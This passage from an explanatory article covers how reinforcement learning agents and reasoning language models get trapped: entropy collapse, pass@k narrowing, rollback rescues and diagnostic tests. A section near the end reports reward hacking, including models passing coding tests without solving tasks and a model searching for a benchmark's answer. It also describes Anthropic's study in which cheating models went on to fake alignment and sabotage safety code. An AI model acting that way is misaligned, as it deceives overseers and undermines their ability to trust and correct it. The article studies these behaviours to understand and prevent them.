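3. Compare each score with the group's average.
4. Make the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the formula for the third step:

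advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

For a group of 16, this works out as follows:

| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. That happens in about 85% of groups when the model solves a problem either 1% or 99% of the time.

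The same arithmetic applies to strategies. If the model uses a better strategy with probability 0.01, the chance that a group of 16 contains no example of it is 0.99¹⁶, or 85%.

| Answers in the group | Chance that the strategy is missing |
|---|---|
| 8 | 92% |
| 16 | 85% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 512 | 0.6% |

Suppose the usual strategy succeeds half the time and the rare one 90% of the time. When the rare strategy appears in a typical group, its average advantage is about +0.8, while the usual strategy's is about 0. Training therefore reinforces the rare strategy, but only in the roughly one group in seven that contains it. If other updates halve the rare strategy's probability, it will be missing from 92% of groups and will be reinforced half as often.

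An entire training run can lose its learning signal. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026), a model with 7 billion parameters fell from solving more than 60% of the problems in a mathematics test to solving 0.2% within 400 training steps. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because almost every attempt now failed, most groups of attempts had equal scores and provided no signal to learn from. The model's score stayed near zero for the rest of the run. This was one run with one seed, but it is a clear case of a competent agent that got worse and could not recover through further training.

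### Entropy collapse

Most runs fail less dramatically. The model improves quickly, then levels off while its policy entropy falls towards zero. Researchers call this entropy collapse. For language models, they usually average entropy across tokens.

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, for 2,400 steps each. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94% and 93%. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an even faster decline in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose entropy fell sharply from about 0.25 within 50 steps and soon approached zero.

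Rewarding a choice lowers entropy if the model already favored it, but can raise entropy if the choice was unlikely. When two options have probabilities of 60% and 40%, raising the first to 70% cuts the entropy from 0.67 to 0.61. When the probabilities are 1% and 99%, raising the first to 2% increases the entropy from 0.06 to 0.10. In practice, the rewarded choices were usually already likely. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, found that their model was consistently more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Training on the correct answers increased that confidence further.

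Low entropy also slows later learning. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a proof that entropy limits the size of the policy gradient. This is similar to the three-action example, where the small probability of a rare action delayed the softmax learner.

#### A formula for the ceiling

Cui and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the relation between entropy H and test performance R in runs that do nothing to maintain entropy:

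R = −a × e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. When entropy reaches zero, performance reaches its ceiling, b − a. The improvement still available at any point is therefore a × (e^H − 1). With invented constants of a = 0.3 and b = 0.75:

| Entropy | Predicted accuracy | Improvement still available |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25.5% | 19.5 points |
| 0.25 | 36.5% | 8.5 points |
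| 0.10 | 41.8% | 3.2 points |
| 0.01 | 44.7% | 0.3 points |

If the formula holds, a developer can estimate the ceiling early in a run, and a model with almost no entropy left will gain almost nothing from more training under the same procedure.

Changing the training procedure can raise this ceiling, though. Cui and colleagues' best remedy, KL-Cov, finds the small share of tokens whose updates would reduce entropy most and penalises large changes to their probabilities. *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for verl, a software library for this kind of training, reports that when entropy had levelled off in the ordinary run, it was still more than ten times as high with KL-Cov. Compared with ordinary training, KL-Cov raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

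#### Whether low entropy is the cause

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. For a model that starts at an entropy of 0.25, e^H is nearly linear in H over the whole run, so the fit mostly shows that accuracy rises as entropy falls and that both level off together. That would also happen if the model had learned all it could from the training problems.

Yu and colleagues compared six training methods at two model sizes and found that entropy did not predict which would do best. One method drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the larger model trained with it scored 71.0% on a test, up from 36.0% before training. At the smaller size, the most accurate model had one of the lowest entropies. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise reports that the correlation between entropy and performance varies greatly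 between tasks, and that performance can keep improving without any loss of entropy.

A likely reason is that average entropy reflects both useful variety and confusion. In Yu and colleagues' models, wrong answers generally had higher entropy than right ones, so some of the decline may come from the model making fewer mistakes. High entropy can also be useless, as it was for the grid agents that wandered at random inside a safe area. A collapse in entropy is a reason to look for lost strategies, but it doesn't establish that the model has lost any useful ones.

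### Which pattern wins

Knowing what a model could do before reinforcement learning helps show what it loses during it, but the pretraining data of most language models are secret or poorly documented. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models from scratch on data they had chosen. The mixture included up to three collections of worked mathematics problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary prose.

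They then trained the models with PPO on school mathematics problems, rewarding each correct answer with 1. With every pretraining mixture, the model was soon writing almost entirely in one format. For the model pretrained on all three, this took less than one pass through the problems and coincided with the largest rise in accuracy. By the end of training, the model was less likely to solve a problem at least once in 64 attempts.

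After reinforcement learning, models usually favored their most accurate answer format, even if it had not been their most common. One model with 150 million parameters first used OpenMathInstruct1's format for 62% of its answers and TinyGSM's for 28%. During training, it shifted to TinyGSM's format, which gave more accurate answers.

Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data. The new model began with a similar split between the two formats, and TinyGSM's was again more accurate, but this time reinforcement learning moved the model to OpenMathInstruct1's format. Overall accuracy fell during the switch and again near the end of training, and it ended up lower than the first model's.

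The language model behaved like the agent that settles for the single coin. The rewards were correct, and the model could already answer in a better format and did so often enough to learn from it, so scarce data on that format can't be the whole explanation. The extra pretraining may have made the worse format easier to reinforce, but the experiment did not test this. Zhao and colleagues also did not train for long enough to establish that the model would never switch back.

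Larger models shifted to a different format. One with a billion parameters ended up writing prose, although prose was its rarest format at the start and the TinyGSM format was more accurate. It still finished with higher accuracy than the small model trained on the same mixture. A format that looks worse at the start of training can have more room to improve, so it is risky to predict the outcome from the starting scores.

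A stronger penalty for moving away from the pretrained model preserved some of the other formats. Accuracy on a single attempt was about the same, and the success rate over 64 attempts no longer fell.

### Better on one attempt, worse on many

The loss of variety shows up when a model gets many attempts. Researchers test for it with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning.

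The trained models solved more problems on one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. As training continued, success on one attempt rose while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

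An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen at once.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A on one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B on one attempt | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average on one attempt | 16% | 45% |
| Average within 256 attempts | 99.7% | 61% |

The trained model earns a much higher training reward than the original, and someone who needs one answer should prefer it. But it is also harder to improve, because a group of 16 attempts at problem B now contains a correct answer 1.6% of the time, down from 28% with the original model.

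One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number. Yue and colleagues checked this by taking the hardest problems each model had solved in a set of school mathematics and reading the reasoning behind the correct answers. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved, and the trained model did for 23 of 25. Coding tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

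Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but do not give it new ones. Their data support this for the open models they tested. The data do not show that reinforcement learning has to work this way, and some later experiments suggest otherwise.

#### The same reward with a different search

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, kept the reward and changed the search method. Evolution strategies add random noise to the model's weights to make variants (here 32), score each one, and move the weights towards those that scored best. Ba and colleagues gave this method and GRPO the same amount of computation.

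After training on easy problems with GRPO, models scored below the original model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised the original model's average score at 1, 16 and 32 attempts, though GRPO raised it more at a single attempt. Since both methods learned from the same checks on the same problems, the narrowing under GRPO must come largely from how it updates the model.

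Even GRPO does not always narrow a model by this measure. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, four of the six smaller trained models solved slightly more problems within 64 attempts than the original. Of the five larger models with reported scores, one matched the original and four solved fewer. Every trained model produced fewer distinct correct strategies than the original, though in some cases the drop was only a few per cent.

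A model can also learn missing strategies from a teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at or beyond the model's limit, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. The method improved success for three model families, both on one attempt and within 256 attempts. This result is compatible with the findings of Yue and colleagues because the new strategies came from the teacher.

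### Longer training when exploration continues

Whether longer training helps depends on what else developers do. Li and colleagues' method, Entrocraft, keeps entropy within a chosen range by leaving some answers out of the update. If entropy is too low, the model trains only on answers that scored no better than the group average. Making a confident mistake less likely spreads its probability over the alternatives, so entropy rises. If entropy is too high, the model trains only on answers that scored at or above that average.

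With this control, models kept improving for up to four times as long, though they still levelled off eventually. The best schedule started with high entropy and steadily reduced it to a slightly lower target. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this control overtook an 8-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way.

Two papers from Nvidia report similar results over thousands of training steps. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a varied set of tasks. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself, which the researchers replaced periodically so that the model could keep changing. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt, which is direct evidence against a fixed limit.

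In *BroRL*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that this recipe also levelled off after about 3,000 steps. More steps with small groups of answers did not restart progress, but sampling hundreds of answers to each problem did. The sampling arithmetic would predict this, since a rare strategy is far more likely to appear in a larger group.

### Rolling back and resuming

All of these methods change training from the start or for a long stretch. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intervened only after a collapse. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images by searching the web, and it could use its search and image tools up to 75 times per question. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. From step 6 onwards, generating those attempts took about 25 minutes per step, so a long plateau would have wasted a lot of time.

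Performance improved at first, then stopped improving as entropy dropped sharply and the model increasingly repeated a narrow set of searches. This repetition matters more in a long search than in a short answer, because what the model looks up early determines what it can find later.

The rescue worked as follows:

1. Track moving averages of entropy and of the score for correct answers. Falling entropy alone does not count as a collapse, since a model that is learning should become more confident. The trigger is a sharp fall in entropy while the score stays flat, over several checks in a row.
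2. Return to the last saved model from before the collapse, here the one from step 20. Restore the optimizer's internal state as well, since it carries momentum from earlier updates.
3. Raise the weight of the entropy bonus to 0.005.
4. Lower the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0000015.
5. Continue until the score levels off again.

Over steps 21 to 25, entropy recovered and the score began to rise again. The resumed run did better on validation questions than the original run, which had continued from the same point without the changes.

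Going back to step 20 probably matters because a collapsed model rarely samples the alternatives, so even a strong bonus would need time to make them common again. Resetting the network helped the robot-control agents, but it would be a poor substitute here because this model has no replay buffer to relearn from and would lose its pretraining.

This is good evidence that the model could learn more than it had in the original run. It is weaker evidence about why the rescue worked, because it is a single run and Tai and colleagues changed the bonus and the learning rate together. The final validation score of 42.3% was also measured with a limit of 75 tool uses. In the main evaluation, with a limit of 50, the model scored 35.7% on the same benchmark, so comparing the 42.3% with earlier scores could overstate the gain if those used a lower limit.

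#### How strong the bonus should be

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that, in preliminary runs, an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.005 prevented collapse better than one with a weight of 0.001 and led to better test results. Cui and colleagues, however, found simple entropy bonuses ineffective, and Xu and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on the weight.

Too much entropy is also harmful. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports lower scores both when entropy collapsed and when it grew without limit. Unlimited growth does harm because a model that answers almost at random seldom produces reasoning worth learning from. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. In the next two versions, entropy exploded instead.

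### Passing the tests without solving the task

More exploration helps only if the model is rewarded for what the developers want. In coding tasks, the reward usually depends on whether a program passes a set of tests, and a model may find ways to pass them without solving the problem. It might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or interfere with the program that runs the tests. This is reward hacking, as when the agent in Boat Race collects reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

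Group-based training can strongly reinforce such tricks. If a problem is so hard that 15 honest attempts fail and one trick passes, the trick gets an advantage of +3.87, the largest possible in a group of 16. Larger groups increase this risk, because a trick with a probability of 0.01 per attempt will appear in almost every group of 512.

Tai and colleagues published a full record of one training attempt in which a model tried to look up the answer in a public benchmark. The question was how many red life rings hung beside a hotel pool in a certain photograph. After about 30 fruitless steps, the model began searching for the benchmark by name and opening pages on sites that host code and datasets. Its output described the goal as finding the question and retrieving the answer. At least seven of its 75 tool uses had this purpose. The model eventually gave the correct answer, 2, after searching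 for the hotel itself, and the record does not establish whether the earlier searches had helped. A judge that scores only the final answer would reward both methods. Tai and colleagues blocked access to such pages in their formal evaluation.

The most detailed study of where this can lead is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because such cheating was possible there. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

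As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. In separate tests, it pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with people who had harmful intentions, and tried to sabotage code for AI safety research.

The researchers then applied standard safety training, which rewards the model for responses that people would approve of, using prompts that resembled ordinary conversations. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent, such as when working on code. This resembles the CoinRun agents' failure, because the training conversations did not distinguish a model that was safe everywhere from one that was safe only in conversation. More of the same training would therefore have been unlikely to remove the remaining misbehavior.

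Three measures worked: preventing the model from cheating, using more varied situations in safety training, and telling the model during the coding training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. After the third, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, apparently because the model no longer associated cheating with being a harmful system.

The experiment does not measure how often this would happen by accident, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose environments that allowed it. It shows that a later round of training can remove a learned behaviour from the situations it covers but leave it in place elsewhere.

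## How to test whether an agent is trapped and why

Anyone who had checked Anthropic's model only in conversation would have concluded that its safety training had worked. Training curves have a similar weakness, because they cover only the situations the agent meets and the data it already has.

### Why the curves are not enough

An agent can still be making progress when its reward curve is flat. When Sun and colleagues gave their language model partial credit for each test its programs passed, the reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. Yet a model warmed up this way later learned to solve nearly every puzzle. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* offers a theoretical explanation. While hard problems earn almost no reward, updates from easier problems keep improving the features that the hard ones need, even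 long after the model has mastered the easier problems.

A falling loss is no better as evidence. Many agents learn values by reducing the Bellman error, which is the mismatch between two of the network's own estimates:

Bellman error = Q(s, a) − (r + γ × Q(s′, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of an action, and the part in brackets is the same kind of target that SAC's critic trains on. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that the estimate and the target can be wrong together. If every estimate is 100 too high and γ is 0.99, the target is 99 too high, so the Bellman error is only 100 − 99 = 1.

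Missing data makes the Bellman error an even less reliable measure of how accurate value estimates are. In a minimal example with two situations and no rewards, every true value is 0. If the data contain only the move from one situation to the other, estimates of 99 and 100 give a Bellman error of zero. In standard benchmark tasks, networks trained to directly minimise the Bellman error reached a lower Bellman error than networks trained in the usual iterative way, but their value estimates were less accurate.

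An agent can be trapped even when its value estimates are accurate. The maze agent that always takes the single coin estimates the coin's value exactly. Falling policy entropy doesn't show whether an agent is trapped, but it is a good reason to start testing.

The tests below are in the order one would run them, starting with a test that needs no trained agent and ending with one that needs many new training runs.

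### Before training, check where random play leads

An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it first learns which actions yield high returns when followed by more random actions. An experimenter can measure these returns by taking each available action many times, acting at random afterwards, and averaging the returns. In the maze, the left turn, towards the single coin, would have the highest average.

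Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested how well this predicts success. They assembled 155 environments from Atari games, grid worlds and the Procgen collection of generated games. They limited episodes to 10–200 steps, which kept each environment small enough for a program to list every state and calculate the best policy. They then trained PPO for 5 million steps in each environment.

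| Is the best action under random play always optimal? | PPO found the best policy | PPO did not | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 | 77% |
| No | 15 | 36 | 29% |

Predictions based only on this property would have been right in 75% of the environments, compared with 61% for always predicting success.

Ranking the actions by random play is not enough, because the right action may lead by too little to notice. This can happen when only one long sequence of actions earns a reward.

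Laidlaw and colleagues' "effective horizon" takes this into account. Imagine a planner that tries every sequence of k actions, plays at random m times after each, takes the first action of the best sequence, and repeats the process from there. With A actions to choose from,

effective horizon H = k + log_A(m)

for the k and m that make H smallest while the planner still finds the best policy at least half of the time. The planner needs T² × A^H steps in total, where T is the length of an episode. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, H is at most 10.2. That gives a limit of about 184 million steps, compared with about 10²⁵ in the worst case for a game of that size. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

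The effective horizon predicted with 86% accuracy whether PPO would succeed. It was equally accurate for DQN, but two older measures reached 85% there, so the improvement was slight. The cut-off was chosen because it worked best on these same environments, so accuracy on new ones would probably be somewhat lower.

These environments were deterministic, so the same actions always had the same results. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added a 25% chance on each step that the previous action would repeat. Choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random still came within 5% of the best possible return in more than half of the environments. They also built an algorithm that explores only at random and looks at most five steps ahead. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN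 solved, and none of those where both failed.

#### How this check can mislead

A good result does not guarantee success. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proved that the action with the highest value under random play is always optimal in a class of tasks that includes mathematics problems for language models. In these tasks, each token extends the text in a predictable way, and the final answer is either right or wrong. A token's value under random play is the chance that random text after it ends in a correct answer. A model that always picks the token with the highest value therefore never enters a dead end while a correct answer is still reachable.

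Language models trained on such problems nevertheless lose strategies and stop improving. If a model has 100,000 tokens to choose from and only one sequence of five tokens is correct, random text succeeds once in 10²⁵ attempts, far too rarely to measure. The training method developed by He and colleagues uses the pretrained model itself to estimate the values. On three mathematics competitions, it beat existing methods by 8.2 percentage points on one attempt and by 16.8 points within 256 attempts.

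A bad result isn't conclusive either, since PPO succeeded in 15 of the 51 environments where random play was misleading. The check covers only exploration, so it can't predict whether training will damage the network or teach it the wrong goal. A full-length game has too many states to list, so an experimenter can only estimate the values by sampling.

### Compare the agent with a reference

An exact solver provides the strongest evidence that a better solution exists. Using one showed that PPO had failed to find the best policy in 60 of the 155 deterministic environments. DQN found the best policy in 24 of those 60 within the same 5 million steps, so another learning algorithm can also serve as a reference.

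Most environments are too large to solve exactly, so experimenters compare the agent with a planner or a human player instead. This comparison can show that an agent is doing badly, but an agent that matches the planner or player may still score far below what is possible. In River Raid, for example, the human record is about 74 times the human tester's score.

The reference must also face the same task as the agent. A planner that reads exact positions from a game's RAM may reach scores that no policy could reach from the screen alone. In that case, the agent may need more information or a network with memory.

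Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that many deep agents discount rewards in tasks that don't call for it. They recommend treating this discounting as a setting of the agent and judging the agent by its undiscounted return. Calculating both the discounted and undiscounted returns helps with diagnosis, because an agent that falls behind only on undiscounted return needs a different discount factor.

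### Compare the policy with its best experience

An agent that falls short of the reference may never have found the better behaviour, or it may have found it and failed to learn it. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, proposes a way to tell these apart:

best experience = highest total reward in any episode the agent has produced

gap = best experience − average return of the learned policy

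To combine results from different games, Berseth divides the gap by the difference between the return of the best experience and that of the untrained policy. If the best episode scored 500, the learned policy averaged 200 and the untrained one averaged 50, the result is 300/450, or about 0.67. A value of 0 means the agent performs as well as its best episode, and 1 means it performs no better than the untrained policy.

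The formula assumes a deterministic environment, where replaying the same actions from the same start earns the same score. For other environments, Berseth averages the best 5% of episodes, either from the whole training run or only from recent experience, such as the replay buffer.

Berseth applied this to PPO and DQN, with four seeds each, on Atari games, their simplified MinAtar versions, the survival game Craftax, and simulated robots. The agents' best experience was two to three times better than their learned policy. There was almost no gap for a simulated cheetah, which standard algorithms handle easily. In the difficult games, the gap did not shrink with further training.

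Adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations raised the agents' returns but also widened the gap. In a shorter summary, Berseth warns that the benefits of new exploration methods are therefore likely to be lost. That seems too pessimistic, because the bonus did raise returns, but the results suggest that exploration was not the only obstacle.

#### Whether the best episode was luck

An agent's best episodes score above its average even when it has nothing left to learn. Suppose its returns follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 50. Its best 5% of episodes average 203, and the best of 1,000 is typically about 262. Those are two to three times the average, the same ratio that Berseth found.

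Some of Berseth's results fit this explanation. When DQN played MinAtar Breakout without its usual random exploratory moves, its score came close to that of its best 5% of episodes, so much of the gap between the two scores came from the random moves. In a deterministic version of MinAtar Space Invaders, however, a large gap remained even without random moves. Luck in the environment can't explain that gap, because repeating the best episode's actions earns the same score every time.

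In a random environment, the best episode can come from a bad decision. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a choice between a safe action that always earns 1 and gambles that lose on average. One gamble earns 1 half of the time but averages −2.5. An agent that copies every episode with a reward of 1 will take this gamble a third of the time and average −0.17, however much data it has. The paper proposes grouping episodes by what the agent did and judging each group by its average return, so that lucky and unlucky results of the same behaviour count together.

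Two simple controls deal with most of the problem:

- Run the saved policy that produced the best episode for many new episodes. If its average falls back to that of the current policy, the episode was probably lucky.
- Run the current policy for as many new episodes as the buffer holds, and compare the best 5% of each set. If they match, the gap reflects ordinary variation.

Averaging the best 5% can also hide a rare discovery. In the maze, one of the first 300 episodes reached the pile. The best 5% are that episode and 14 that reached the coin, so their average return is 1.16, barely above the 0.90 for reaching the coin. It therefore helps to look at the single best episode as well, and to check whether the buffer still holds it.

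A large gap that remains after these controls suggests that the agent is failing to learn from good data, while a small gap with a score well below the reference suggests that it lacks good data.

### Test situations that break the training pattern

An agent can match every reference in training and still have learned the wrong goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) suggests viewing such agents, including those of Langosco and colleagues, as exploiting an inaccurate model of the world. In this view, the training levels are the model, and the agent's behaviour works better in them than in the situations it meets later.

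To detect this, an experimenter needs distinguishing levels and two scores for each, one for the intended goal and one for the proxy goal. For a mouse that should find cheese but may have learned to go to the corner, the results might look like this:

| Reached the cheese | Reached the corner | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | It learned the intended goal |
| 10% | 90% | It learned the proxy goal |
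| 10% | 10% | It is lost |
| 50% | 50% | It responds to both, perhaps depending on the layout |

If we score only whether the mouse reaches the cheese, a mouse that navigates well but has the wrong goal would look the same as one that can't find its way. More practice on the usual levels might help the lost mouse, but not the one with the wrong goal.

An unfamiliar appearance can spoil the test. Changing only the colours in River Raid ruined the agents' scores, so a mouse might fail simply because the maze looks new. To control for this, the experimenter can use levels that look equally unfamiliar but still have the cheese in the corner. If the mouse fails there too, the experimenter can infer little about its goal from the test. The experimenter should also allow for accidental successes, as Langosco and colleagues did with their invisible coin.

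A mouse that follows a particular wall pattern would score badly on reaching both the cheese and the corner. It would seem lost unless the testers also measured how well it followed the pattern.

### Change one thing and continue training

The tests so far narrow down the cause, but an intervention gives the best evidence. The experimenter makes several copies of the stuck agent, including its network and replay buffer, leaves one unchanged, and changes one thing in each of the others. All the copies then train for the same number of additional steps. The experimenter needs the unchanged copy to tell whether a change helped or the agent just needed more training.

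The budget should be counted in steps rather than episodes, as Patterson and colleagues recommend for measuring learning, because episodes differ in length. In the maze, 1,000 trips to the coin take 2,000 steps, while 1,000 direct trips to the pile take 8,000.

| Change | What it suggests if the agent escapes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training only | The agent was learning slowly | The budget may still be too short |
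| Fresh network, same stored data | The old network was damaged | The fresh network may have found new data of its own |
| More exploration | The agent lacked experience of the better solution | The wrong kind of exploration may fail |
| Examples of the better solution | The agent lacked experience of the better solution | They may show behaviour the agent could never have found alone |

The fresh network should keep playing as it trains, because networks that learn only from another agent's data often fail even when the data are good. A second fresh network that starts with an empty buffer is the control. If both succeed, the stored data weren't essential, and the original agent may just have had an unlucky start.

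If one method of increasing exploration doesn't help, that is only weak evidence against poor exploration as the cause, because there are many ways to explore. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes an agent that adjusted the settings of another search program. Raising the share of random actions from 20% to as much as 50% made almost no difference to how the agent learned. The researchers then turned to a more sophisticated method, which shifts the rewards to make the agent explore.

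*POPE* (2026) reports a similar failure in a language model with 4 billion parameters. Several standard ways of encouraging varied tokens made only a few hard problems solvable, and entropy grew out of control. Making each token more random did not improve the search for solutions.

One test is to add examples of the better solution to the agent's training, then resume ordinary training. If the agent adopts the better behaviour and keeps it, it probably lacked experience. If it adopts the behaviour and then drifts back, ordinary training favours the worse solution. The cause could be the reward, the discount factor or the way the network represents its input.

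In small problems, researchers can replace part of the algorithm with a perfect version, called an oracle. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used oracles to separate errors caused by the network, by limited samples and by training targets that keep changing.

### How many runs are enough

Copies of one agent can behave differently, and so can agents trained from scratch with the same settings. Patterson and colleagues trained 30 agents with one algorithm on a simple maze that each was able to learn, and found a large difference between the best and the worst. They attribute such differences to the agents' random starting weights and the different experiences each one collects.

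Suppose each run has a probability p of escaping within the budget. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n stay trapped is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with this result at the 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all of which stayed trapped | Escape probability could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
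| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even if all five of five runs are trapped, the true escape rate could still be nearly half, since the 95% upper confidence bound is 45%. If none of n runs escapes and n is larger, the bound is about 3/n.

The length of each run matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose all five runs stayed trapped for 20 million additional steps, and that escape is equally likely at any time. This result is compatible with an escape probability of 45% per 20 million steps, in which case 99.7% of runs would escape within 200 million.

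Similar arithmetic shows whether a change really helped. Imagine five unchanged runs that all stay trapped and five changed runs, some of which escape. If the change made no difference, the chance that every escape would fall in the changed group is:

| Changed runs that escaped | Probability if the change made no difference |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 8.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.4% |

With five runs in each group, a change must free at least four agents to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. Someone who tries many changes needs a stricter threshold, since one may seem to work by chance.

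Comparing average scores takes even more runs. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, examined a common way of calculating 95% confidence intervals when comparing algorithms over a set of environments. The intervals were unreliable with fewer than about 100 seeds per algorithm in each environment. Counting escapes avoids that method, but the experimenter must decide what counts as an escape before looking at the results.

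### From results to causes

No single test identifies the cause, but the combination of results often does.

| Likely cause | Score compared with the reference | Other signs | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learning | Lower | Some unchanged runs escape later | Longer training |
| Too little experience of the better solution | Lower | The policy does about as well as the best episodes in its buffer | Better exploration, or examples |
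| Damaged network | Lower | The buffer holds much better episodes, and they were not luck | A fresh network with the same data |
| Unsuitable network | Lower | Fresh networks of the same kind also fail, even with good examples | A larger network, or one with memory |
| Wrong goal | Equal on training levels | High proxy score and low intended score on distinguishing levels | More distinguishing levels |
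| Faulty reward or discount factor | Equal on the training objective, lower on the designer's measure | The agent drifts back after learning the better behaviour | Correcting the reward or discount factor |

An agent can have more than one of these problems, so fixing only one fault might not free it.

A hypothetical robot works in a simulated, deterministic warehouse. It earns 1 point for each small parcel from a nearby shelf and 5 points for each large parcel from the far end. It has trained for 10 million steps, and its score has stayed at 12 points since step 2 million.

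When an agent plays randomly, heading for the nearby shelf earns 3 points on average and heading for the far end earns 1, so the environment could well mislead an untrained agent. A planner with the same view of the warehouse scores 40 by collecting large parcels. It also outscores the trained agent when rewards are discounted as they were in training, so the objective favours the better solution.

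The best 5% of episodes in the robot's buffer average 13 points. A much older episode, no longer in the buffer, scored 31, and replaying its actions earns 31 again. The robot once found large parcels but no longer has any such experience to learn from.

The experimenters then put large parcels on the nearby shelf and small ones at the far end. The robot collects the large parcels in 46 of 50 layouts, so it has not learned to seek only small ones. Finally, the experimenters train ten copies under each of five conditions, all for 100 million more steps.

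| Condition | Copies that escaped |
|---|---|
| No change | 0 of 10 |
| Fresh network, same buffer | 1 of 10 |
| Twice as many random actions | 2 of 10 |
| Bonus for unfamiliar places | 9 of 10 |
| Twenty recorded trips to the far end | 10 of 10 |

The robot's main problem is too little experience of the better solution. Its network may also have minor damage, but one escape in ten is no evidence of it. Doubling the random actions may have helped slightly, though a difference of two escapes to none would occur by chance about 24% of the time. The bonus is probably the most practical remedy, because it works nearly as well as the recorded trips and requires no recording. The unchanged robot counts as trapped on a budget of 100 million steps, although up to 26% of such runs might still escape within that time.
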